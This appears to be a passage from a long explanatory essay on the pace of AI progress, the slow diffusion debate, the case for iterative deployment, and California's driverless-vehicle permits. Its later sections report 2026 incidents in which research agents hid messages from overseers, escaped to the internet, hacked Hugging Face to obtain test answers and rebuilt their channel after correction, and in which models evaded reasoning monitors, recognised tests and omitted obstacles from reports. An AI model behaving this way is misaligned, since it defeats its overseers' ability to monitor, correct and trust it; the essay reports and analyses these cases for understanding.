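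The index and the laboratories' figures can both be right. Research that Claude led in August will affect models released months later, so the index may not show a faster pace yet. Claude may also have taken over the work that was easiest to hand over, but not the tasks that slow down the rest of the research. A faster rise in the index over the next year would favour the first explanation. No laboratory publishes the share of its research spending that goes on running AI researchers, which is the most useful missing number.

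Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective computing (chips and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because if r is 1 or less, an AI could build its successor without the pace of progress increasing.

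Cunningham and colleagues think that any near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow than broad. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, and these abilities also help advance AI research. Abilities that are harder to check, or that depend on data nobody has collected, could keep improving at the old rate. A laboratory might then have a system that writes training code far better than any person, while the version it sells to hospitals is only somewhat better than last year's.

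## Why products spread more slowly than capabilities grow

A hospital gains little from a better AI model until somebody has built a product around it, tested the product on real patients and trained the staff to use it. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such steps to delay AI's largest effects by decades, however quickly the models improve. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly.

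They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods. Innovation, which they use in a narrow sense, turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, including changes to organisations, social norms and laws. Narayanan gave a talk on the essay at a World Bank conference, in which he matched each stage with an example, a way of measuring it and some causes of delay:

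| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps people at work | Systems that are capable but unreliable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, worries about safety |
| Diffusion | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

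Later stages also provide information that is useful in earlier ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, behaved erratically in long conversations when it was released in 2023. Its developers evidently had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns, and they learned of the problem from customers who did.

### Safety in high-stakes uses

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these tools used regression, a decades-old statistical method, with a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for relying on simpler methods. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee everything that could go wrong when it is used outside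 testing.

Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, developed the tool and found it highly accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool had learned to predict sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat it. This was an excellent clue in old records, but on a ward the tool has to warn the doctor before any antibiotics are prescribed, when the record doesn't yet contain that clue.

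Better auditing would catch more of these errors, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the methods need further development. Regulation also adds delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

### Knowledge that comes only from use

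AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more conditions and collect better data. This took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers' complaints are less dangerous, but they still cost too much for companies to let an AI learn by making thousands of them.

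Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten. Staff know how things are usually done and whom to ask when something goes wrong, and no training data contain this. An AI might have to learn such things separately in each industry, or even in each firm. Privacy rules and trade secrets make it harder for one firm to benefit from another's experience.

Exam results are weak evidence of how useful a model will be in a job, because the parts of a job that are easiest to score are often the least important in determining whether a machine can do it. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a court filing is harder to score because it has no single correct answer and experienced lawyers disagree about strategy.

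### Reorganising firms

Productivity statistics showed little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The economic historian Paul David found that this was partly due to inertia, but also that factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. They worked out how to do this by experiment, across many industries.

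Offices may need similar changes before they gain much from AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later reply to their readers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that AI often speeds up work that wasn't a bottleneck, because earlier software had already made it quick. The bottleneck may instead be regulations or an institution that nobody can reform. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious.

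### Two claims about delay

These arguments support a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker one is that AI's economic effects will arrive well after the abilities that make them possible. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit.

The stronger claim is that slow adoption also slows the growth of capabilities. One of Narayanan's slides reads "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". His reason is that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. He uses "innovation" to mean making products, so the limit need not apply to the underlying models. *Lab vs. Life*, an account of the essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, takes the claim to cover the models too, so that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous round is in wide use.

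If the stronger claim is true, there will be time for product testing, because nobody can build a far more powerful AI until customers have spent years with a less powerful one. If only the weaker claim is true, a laboratory could have a system far beyond anything customers have tried, while the economy looks much as it did before.

### The critics

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within a few years. He argues that they looked at the most cautious users, when the most eager ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, millions of dollars and training sessions to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a question into ChatGPT, often without the hospital knowing. Alexander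 cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He thinks AI spreads this easily because it fits into existing work as a paralegal or junior colleague would, without requiring anyone to rebuild a factory.

Programming is the critics' best example. In the winter of 2025–26, Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers, and most had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents that write it. He calls the speed of this change stunning in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, though developers with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the original essay that better models did not remove the work of building a product, since a social media recommendation system can need a million lines of hand-written code around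 the model. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) responds that models now write such code too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code.

The critics also doubt that learning a job has to be slow. Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. He concludes that driverless cars took decades because current AI learns inefficiently from its data, and developers may fix that. This is a good argument about learning, but a company must also show that its cars are safe. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a perfect driver would have to cover a very large number of miles to prove it was safe.

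*Lab vs. Life* describes several other ways AI could avoid this delay. Developers can improve some abilities, such as programming, in the laboratory, and an AI that became extremely good at programming might learn skills that carry over to other work. AI might also adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. And firms that adopt AI recklessly could outcompete careful ones, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws.

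A comment on the blog post *why software automation is hard* objects to the argument about unwritten knowledge. Suppose all but one of a company's experienced engineers leave, and the remaining engineer has to teach the company's unwritten rules to their replacements. The replacements could surely learn them, so it is unclear why an AI could not learn the same way. Unwritten knowledge is therefore probably not a permanent barrier. But new employees take months to learn a complicated system, and an AI that needed similar help would also arrive gradually.

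### The authors' replies

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people confuse access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but many were trying it out of curiosity, and a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

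The last figure helps their case less than it seems to. Users had to choose a thinking model from a menu until OpenAI's GPT-5 began deciding automatically when to think, and use of the thinking models then rose dramatically. This supports their view that building products matters as much as building models, but it also shows that a single product update can end some delays in a day.

They treat the figures on doctors in the same way. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. In 2024 about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. That is so far below Alexander's 76% that the two surveys must have used different questions or sampled very different doctors. Neither survey shows doctors handing decisions over to AI, and Alexander, a doctor himself, describes colleagues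 who use it to check treatment plans they have already written.

Companies, including AI developers themselves, still pay people to install AI instead of having it install itself. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models to tasks like recommending pesticides for a particular farm. This could change as AI improves.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest objection for Narayanan and Kapoor. They say in their guide that AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design, but admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. Narayanan (2026) gives this exception more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, where he says the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps through self-improvement. He still argues that no laboratory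 milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview from the same year, he expects the transformation to take decades.

### What surveys of firms show

The most useful surveys repeat the same question over time. Suppose one finds that the share of firms using AI has risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI after nearly five more years and 80% after nearly ten. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, which speeds up before it levels off. In this example, the ratio of users to non-users grew by about 28% in eight months. If it kept growing at that rate, adoption would follow such a curve and reach half of all firms in a little over three years and 80% in about seven.

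Either path would be much faster than electricity's but would still take years, and it would only get firms to start using AI. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI counts a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one whose whole business depends on AI.

Surveys of firms can't settle the stronger claim, because they measure how many firms use AI, not what AI can do. A narrower claim about particular kinds of work may be right. Programmers use AI the most, and AI has improved most at programming, so feedback from use could have helped. But a computer can test much of a program without a customer, which isn't true of nursing or running a warehouse.

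Counting hours gives a lower estimate of AI adoption than counting users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about a quarter more output for each hour in which people used AI. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults in their first three years, but they were expensive, and their owners may have spent more time on them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that personal computers are an unfair comparison and that smartphones or social media, which spread within years, are better ones. It adds that a survey of adults misses AI that companies have built into their own software. This criticism is fair, and the figures are now two years old.

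Firms that use AI often notice little effect. *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a February 2026 article in The Indian Express, reports a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll of employees in late 2025, 38% said their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as three months earlier. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that the spread of AI felt "surprisingly slow" compared with what was possible.

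### More code, but not much more software

AI should spread more easily in software development than in other industries, because the work needs no new factories and programmers adopted AI quickly. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI agents led them to write eight times as many lines of code but release only 30% more software.

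The newsletter's explanation is that programmers spend much of their time deciding what to build and then checking that it works, and AI has mainly sped up the writing in between. A 2019 paper that it cites found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. A simple calculation shows whether this could account for the result. If writing code takes a share s of the work and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, output changes by this factor:

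output = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/8]

Output rises by about 9% if s is 9% and more than doubles if s is 61%. A 30% rise requires s to be about 26%, which is well within this range, so the explanation fits. On these assumptions, even instant coding would raise output by only 36%, and any larger gain would have to come from faster decisions and checks.

The calculation overstates AI's contribution by treating eight times as much code as eight times as much useful work. In SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to share them, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in what the programmers saved. Counting releases understates AI's contribution, because it misses tools that people make for themselves and never publish, and because a release can contain more improvements than it used to.

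More releases don't necessarily lead people to use more software, either. People need a reason and the time to try a new product, and cheaper code doesn't provide those.

According to the newsletter, better AI won't remove these limits, because people will still have to decide what they want and take responsibility for the result. This is partly a prediction about what people will choose. A company could let an AI decide what to build and publish the result unchecked. The newsletter's argument against this is that today's systems are too unreliable. If they become reliable, only law, custom or caution will keep people making these decisions and taking responsibility for them.

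Slow diffusion also gives no protection against people who can use AI without changing an organisation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that attackers can cause harm this way. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict what companies release. AI laboratories are another exception. Alexander expects little delay inside them because they face little regulation and are very skilled at using AI, and he counts them, along with the government and the military, among the users who matter most.

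## The argument for learning by releasing products in stages

Slow adoption gives people time to prepare for AI, but they discover a system's flaws only when somebody uses it. OpenAI therefore favours iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each one.

OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond* argued that a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves, let the economy adapt, and let governments put rules in place, all while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also thought that planning without such experience was very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. If a company kept its work private until the end, it would first discover its mistakes in its most powerful system and have only one chance to get things right.

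OpenAI restated the argument in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. It reasoned that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing products helps safety.

In 2023 OpenAI said it would change its plans for gradual releases if they began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race. It also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if the early ones were slow.

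OpenAI did not set the argument out formally, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Capability rises in small steps.
2. Lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.
3. Failures in use are visible and recoverable.
4. Developers and institutions correct these failures before the next step.
5. The systems that the public tests are close to the strongest in existence.

### The staged release of GPT-2

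OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019, with GPT-2. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.6 billion, came out nine months after the first version, according to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

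OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes what the company and its partners learned during the staged release. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right a little over 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought they would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time to be useful.

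Such high accuracy is necessary because people write most text. Suppose machines wrote 100 of 10,000 articles. A detector that is right 95% of the time would flag 95 of these, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 human articles, so people would have written about five in six of the articles it flags. At 99.9% accuracy, that falls to about one in eleven.

OpenAI could not control the pace alone. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a language model five times as large. None of the groups had published a copy of the full model, so releasing it in stages still gained some time, but probably months rather than years.

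In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an example of "outsized caution", which it said made sense only for people who expected a sudden leap to AGI. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, had helped plan the release and disagreed. Nolan (2025) reported his response in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage said that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of this caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. The 2019 follow-up supports him, because OpenAI wrote there that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to publish the full model.

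Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the new account implied that a company should keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but this doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because a precaution against a one-in-ten risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew beforehand what GPT-2 would do, and that the purpose of releasing in stages is to find out while the developer can still stop.

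### Whether the steps are small

Small steps make progress safer only if people learn something from one release that makes the next one safer. Suppose a company makes ten releases, each with a 2% chance of causing irreparable harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%. Splitting each release into two, each with a 1% risk, leaves the total at about 18%. If instead the first of the ten releases carries a 2% risk and each later one carries a fifth less risk than the one before, the total falls to about 9%.

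Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little from one another. Mowshowitz thinks several of them already marked a sharp change, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first thinking model. He doesn't expect AI to go from being of little use to improving itself in one step, but he worries that precautions designed for one model may fail on the next, even if the next one is only moderately more capable.

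A developer can make the steps smaller for the public by starting with a reduced version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by switching off the most dangerous functions. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that it might limit some future systems to trusted users, or release only the tools an AI had made and not the AI itself. These measures don't make the steps smaller inside the company, where staff work with the full system from the first day.

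### Whether the lessons carry over

OpenAI conceded in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Scott Alexander illustrated the problem in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, his reply to the company's 2023 statement on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that safety researchers who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI. Similarly, researchers in 2023 could study how to stop a chatbot from using bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no AI could invent them yet.

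The lessons could also fail once a system can resist correction. With a weak system, the developer sees bad behaviour, retrains the model and checks that the behaviour has stopped. A stronger system might recognise the check and behave well only until it ends, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that waits until it can hide everything. The developer would then record a success and apply the same method to the next model. Mowshowitz expects safety methods to stop working at about the time failures become far more dangerous, because the same abilities cause both.

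This objection applies mainly to lessons about how a model behaves. Lessons about the people and equipment around it should last longer. If a company discovers that nobody had the authority to stop an experiment, it can give someone that authority, which will still be useful with a much more capable model. Cutting a test computer off from the internet will also still be useful, although a stronger system might find a way around a barrier that contained a weaker one.

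Alexander suggests that OpenAI's supporters might also reply that an AI only a little cleverer than people would be dangerous enough to study realistically, but would probably still cooperate most of the time and could even help with the research. On this view, the most valuable lessons would come from the last systems before the dangerous ones, so it would help to have those systems for as long as possible. A slow takeoff makes this more likely, but OpenAI expected the final stages to be quick.

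### Whether failures are visible and recoverable

A company can learn a lot from its users about errors that annoy them, but much less about uses they want to hide. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023, they published the conversations, and nobody was hurt. But a swindler who writes convincing letters with a language model won't report how well it worked, and the tools available in 2019 for detecting machine-written text would have produced mostly false accusations.

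Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objects that the public may encounter harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. He told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", which he said no other industry could do. A company can partly answer this objection by testing each model privately, then releasing it to a few users. OpenAI does test its models before release, but its 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment of this kind. Trager also thought the company had not shown that its new standards were better than its old ones.

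A company can undo a failure more fully if the model runs on its own computers, because it can then change or withdraw the model within a day. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy for good. Mowshowitz therefore thinks a company can responsibly be much bolder with closed releases than with open ones. GPT-2 was an open release, so OpenAI could not have taken back a version it had published, only withheld the next one.

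### Whether anyone corrects them in time

Alexander's main criticism is that OpenAI's argument supports a much slower policy than the one OpenAI follows. Somebody who believed the argument would release one AI, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023 and was already preparing GPT-4. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not save up its research in secret and release it all at once.

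Alexander then guessed at the reasoning behind the faster pace. A cautious company with a two-year lead can give up that lead only once, and safety researchers would gain more from two extra years just before dangerous systems appear than from two now. Fast progress now may also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so later progress would depend on buying more computers, which takes time and attracts attention. Finally, a frightening accident with a weaker AI would do more good five years before a catastrophe was possible than five months before, because governments would have time to respond.

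All of these arguments involve giving up time now to gain time later, and Alexander thinks the loss is large. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031 within about a year. Although he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, the new date left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. He also doubted that a lead would last, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. Safety researchers told him that existing systems already gave them plenty to study. The plan also requires companies that are racing today to become careful when the most money is at stake.

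Releases may speed up the race. Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT a "starting gun" that greatly increased interest in AI and spending on it, brought OpenAI a lot of capital and helped turn it into a product company. Competitors can also learn from a released model, sometimes by training their own models on its answers. If he is right, iterative deployment shortens the time available for correcting mistakes, and the argument for it depends on having enough of that time.

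This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same years without ChatGPT. Competitors caught up so quickly that they must already have known most of what they needed, which suggests that the race would have happened anyway. But the investment that followed ChatGPT probably sped it up. A company that kept its models private might slow its competitors a little, but the public would have no experience of the technology.

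### Whether the public tests the strongest systems

Customers can only find faults in the models they use. If a company's best private system is a year ahead of its products, the public adapts to an old model and regulators write rules for it, while the company's staff deal with new dangers on their own.

Commercial pressure limits this gap, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell, but caution widens it. Delaying a dangerous model to make it safe protects customers, but it also leaves them with experience of only a weaker system. Outside evaluators can partly make up for this by testing models before release, though they cannot reproduce the variety of mistakes and uses that millions of customers discover.

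### The agents that left their tests

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. During training, AI agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access, began leaving messages for one another in shared software and found a way to reach the internet. In July the company tested one of the models on 898 tasks that involved attacking software, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of these agents already had the answers. They continued because they had read that the test also checked how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they gained nothing from the attack.

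Other companies have had similar incidents. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python code. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some broke into outside sites, so far without serious consequences.

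The OpenAI incident counts against the premise that the public tests the strongest systems. An internal research model was mainly responsible, so no customer could have discovered the problem first. OpenAI learned from a test in which it had deliberately reduced the safeguards, which shows the value of testing but not of releasing products.

The failure was also slow to become visible. An agent left the first message on May 12, and later that month one of OpenAI's teams noticed such messages and some forbidden internet use. The managers who dealt with a related breakdown in July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI's security alarm went off on July 19, 68 days after the first message and eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on July 16. The damage seems to have been recoverable, though, since the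 agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI's first attempt at a correction failed within a day. By July 8 its staff had rebuilt the shared software, which erased the agents' messages, but on the same day the agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. They did this to find the answers to a test, and there is no evidence that they had a long-term plan to resist their developers. The worry that AI systems might resist correction is therefore no longer purely theoretical, although people stopped these agents once they understood what was happening.

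The incident gives some support to the premise that lessons from weak systems apply to stronger ones. OpenAI blames it largely on reward hacking, in which an AI earns credit for a task in a way its developers did not intend. Researchers had seen this a decade earlier, when a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. The weak system showed what kind of failure to expect, but knowing this did not prevent a far more serious version.

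### The pauses in training

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also built a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff should stop the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

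In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and the agents found unknown flaws and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, with the models cut off from the internet.

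The evaluators METR and Redwood Research later disclosed further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in 2026. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this claim, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

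Anthropic has slowed down too. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends on how developers build and test AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he has moved the start of the next model's training from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. He described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

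A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. The company also kept selling new products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. The complaint about checking is fair, but the post also notes that in its October prospectus, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay itself is probably real.

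These pauses are stronger evidence than anything from 2023 that developers correct failures before the next step. Both companies gave up time in a competitive market, and OpenAI found flaws during its pause. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI's second escape came within weeks of its August repairs. The companies also chose when to stop and restart, and they may not remain willing to pause if a competitor takes the lead.

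### Restricted and withheld models

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cybersecurity risk level it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber functions. OpenAI had suggested this kind of limited release in 2025. Limiting access makes misuse easier to contain, but it also means that most customers cannot help test the functions that matter most.

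Later that month OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer withholding a model because of its faults, and it shows that private tests can catch such faults before release.

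OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. In an internal test using recently disclosed flaws in browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol did so in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks earlier. The prices in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) imply that Sol costs developers a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra did. None of the models could break into a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest challenges.

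Overall capability rose fairly steadily on the Epoch index in 2026, which fits the premise that progress comes in small steps. But this ability, one of the most dangerous, rose much faster and became much cheaper within a few months. OpenAI responded by tightening its default restrictions and admitted that the tighter restrictions would also obstruct some legitimate security research.

The corrections after GPT-6.1 were incomplete. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, even though OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting. In early tests, the new models were also worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted the models' limits and said it was investigating the omissions. It also published these results, so anyone deciding whether to use the models could at least see the failures.

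Other results cast doubt on how much developers can learn from such tests. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to detect bad behaviour. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that this monitoring worked substantially less well on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading it in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz concludes that the monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will have little, but concedes that monitors which see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. The argument for iterative deployment relies on good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour in use. These results weaken that evidence, though they don't show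 that the model behaves badly when unobserved.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers seven weeks after OpenAI withheld its predecessor, so the public did not fall far behind. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model for longer, from February to June 2026. Epoch measured progress of 14 points a year on its index, which is nearly five points in four months. If progress became four times as fast, the same delay would equal almost 19 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

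## How staged testing of driverless vehicles changed the rules in California

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, but a company that wants to put a driverless vehicle on a public road in California has to ask the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). California has allowed testing with a safety driver since 2014 and without one since 2018, so its rules have had more than a decade to develop alongside the vehicles. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company and a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, now runs more than 1,000 vehicles in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Companies have only just begun testing driverless trucks in California, and the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, want a court to throw out the rules that allow the tests.

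### The permit ladder

In California, a company needs a separate permit for each of three stages. It tests its vehicles with a safety driver who can take over, then tests them with nobody at the wheel, and may then offer them commercially. On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that set a minimum distance for each testing stage. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the minimum is 50,000 miles per stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Before then, companies could not test autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which include most freight trucks, in California.

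Truck makers can drive up to 400,000 of the miles required at each stage in other states, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. They therefore need to drive only 200,000 of the million required miles in California.

Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the law firm Covington, it must cover at least 14 areas of safety, and the DMV will judge its content, with outside experts if necessary. For nearly a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, had only encouraged companies to assess their own safety. Most sent in general descriptions of their products, which NHTSA neither approved nor commented on.

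A permit covers only the operation that the company described. To make any of seven kinds of change, such as raising the level of automation or running on different days, the company needs a modified permit and must meet further mileage and evidence requirements. This is sensible, because vehicles that behave well under one set of conditions may not do so under another. It also slows companies down, possibly even when the change would make the vehicles safer.

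The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if testing has convinced it that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, which gives the DMV a lot of discretion. It can raise its standards as it learns more, but companies can't know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

### What test miles can prove

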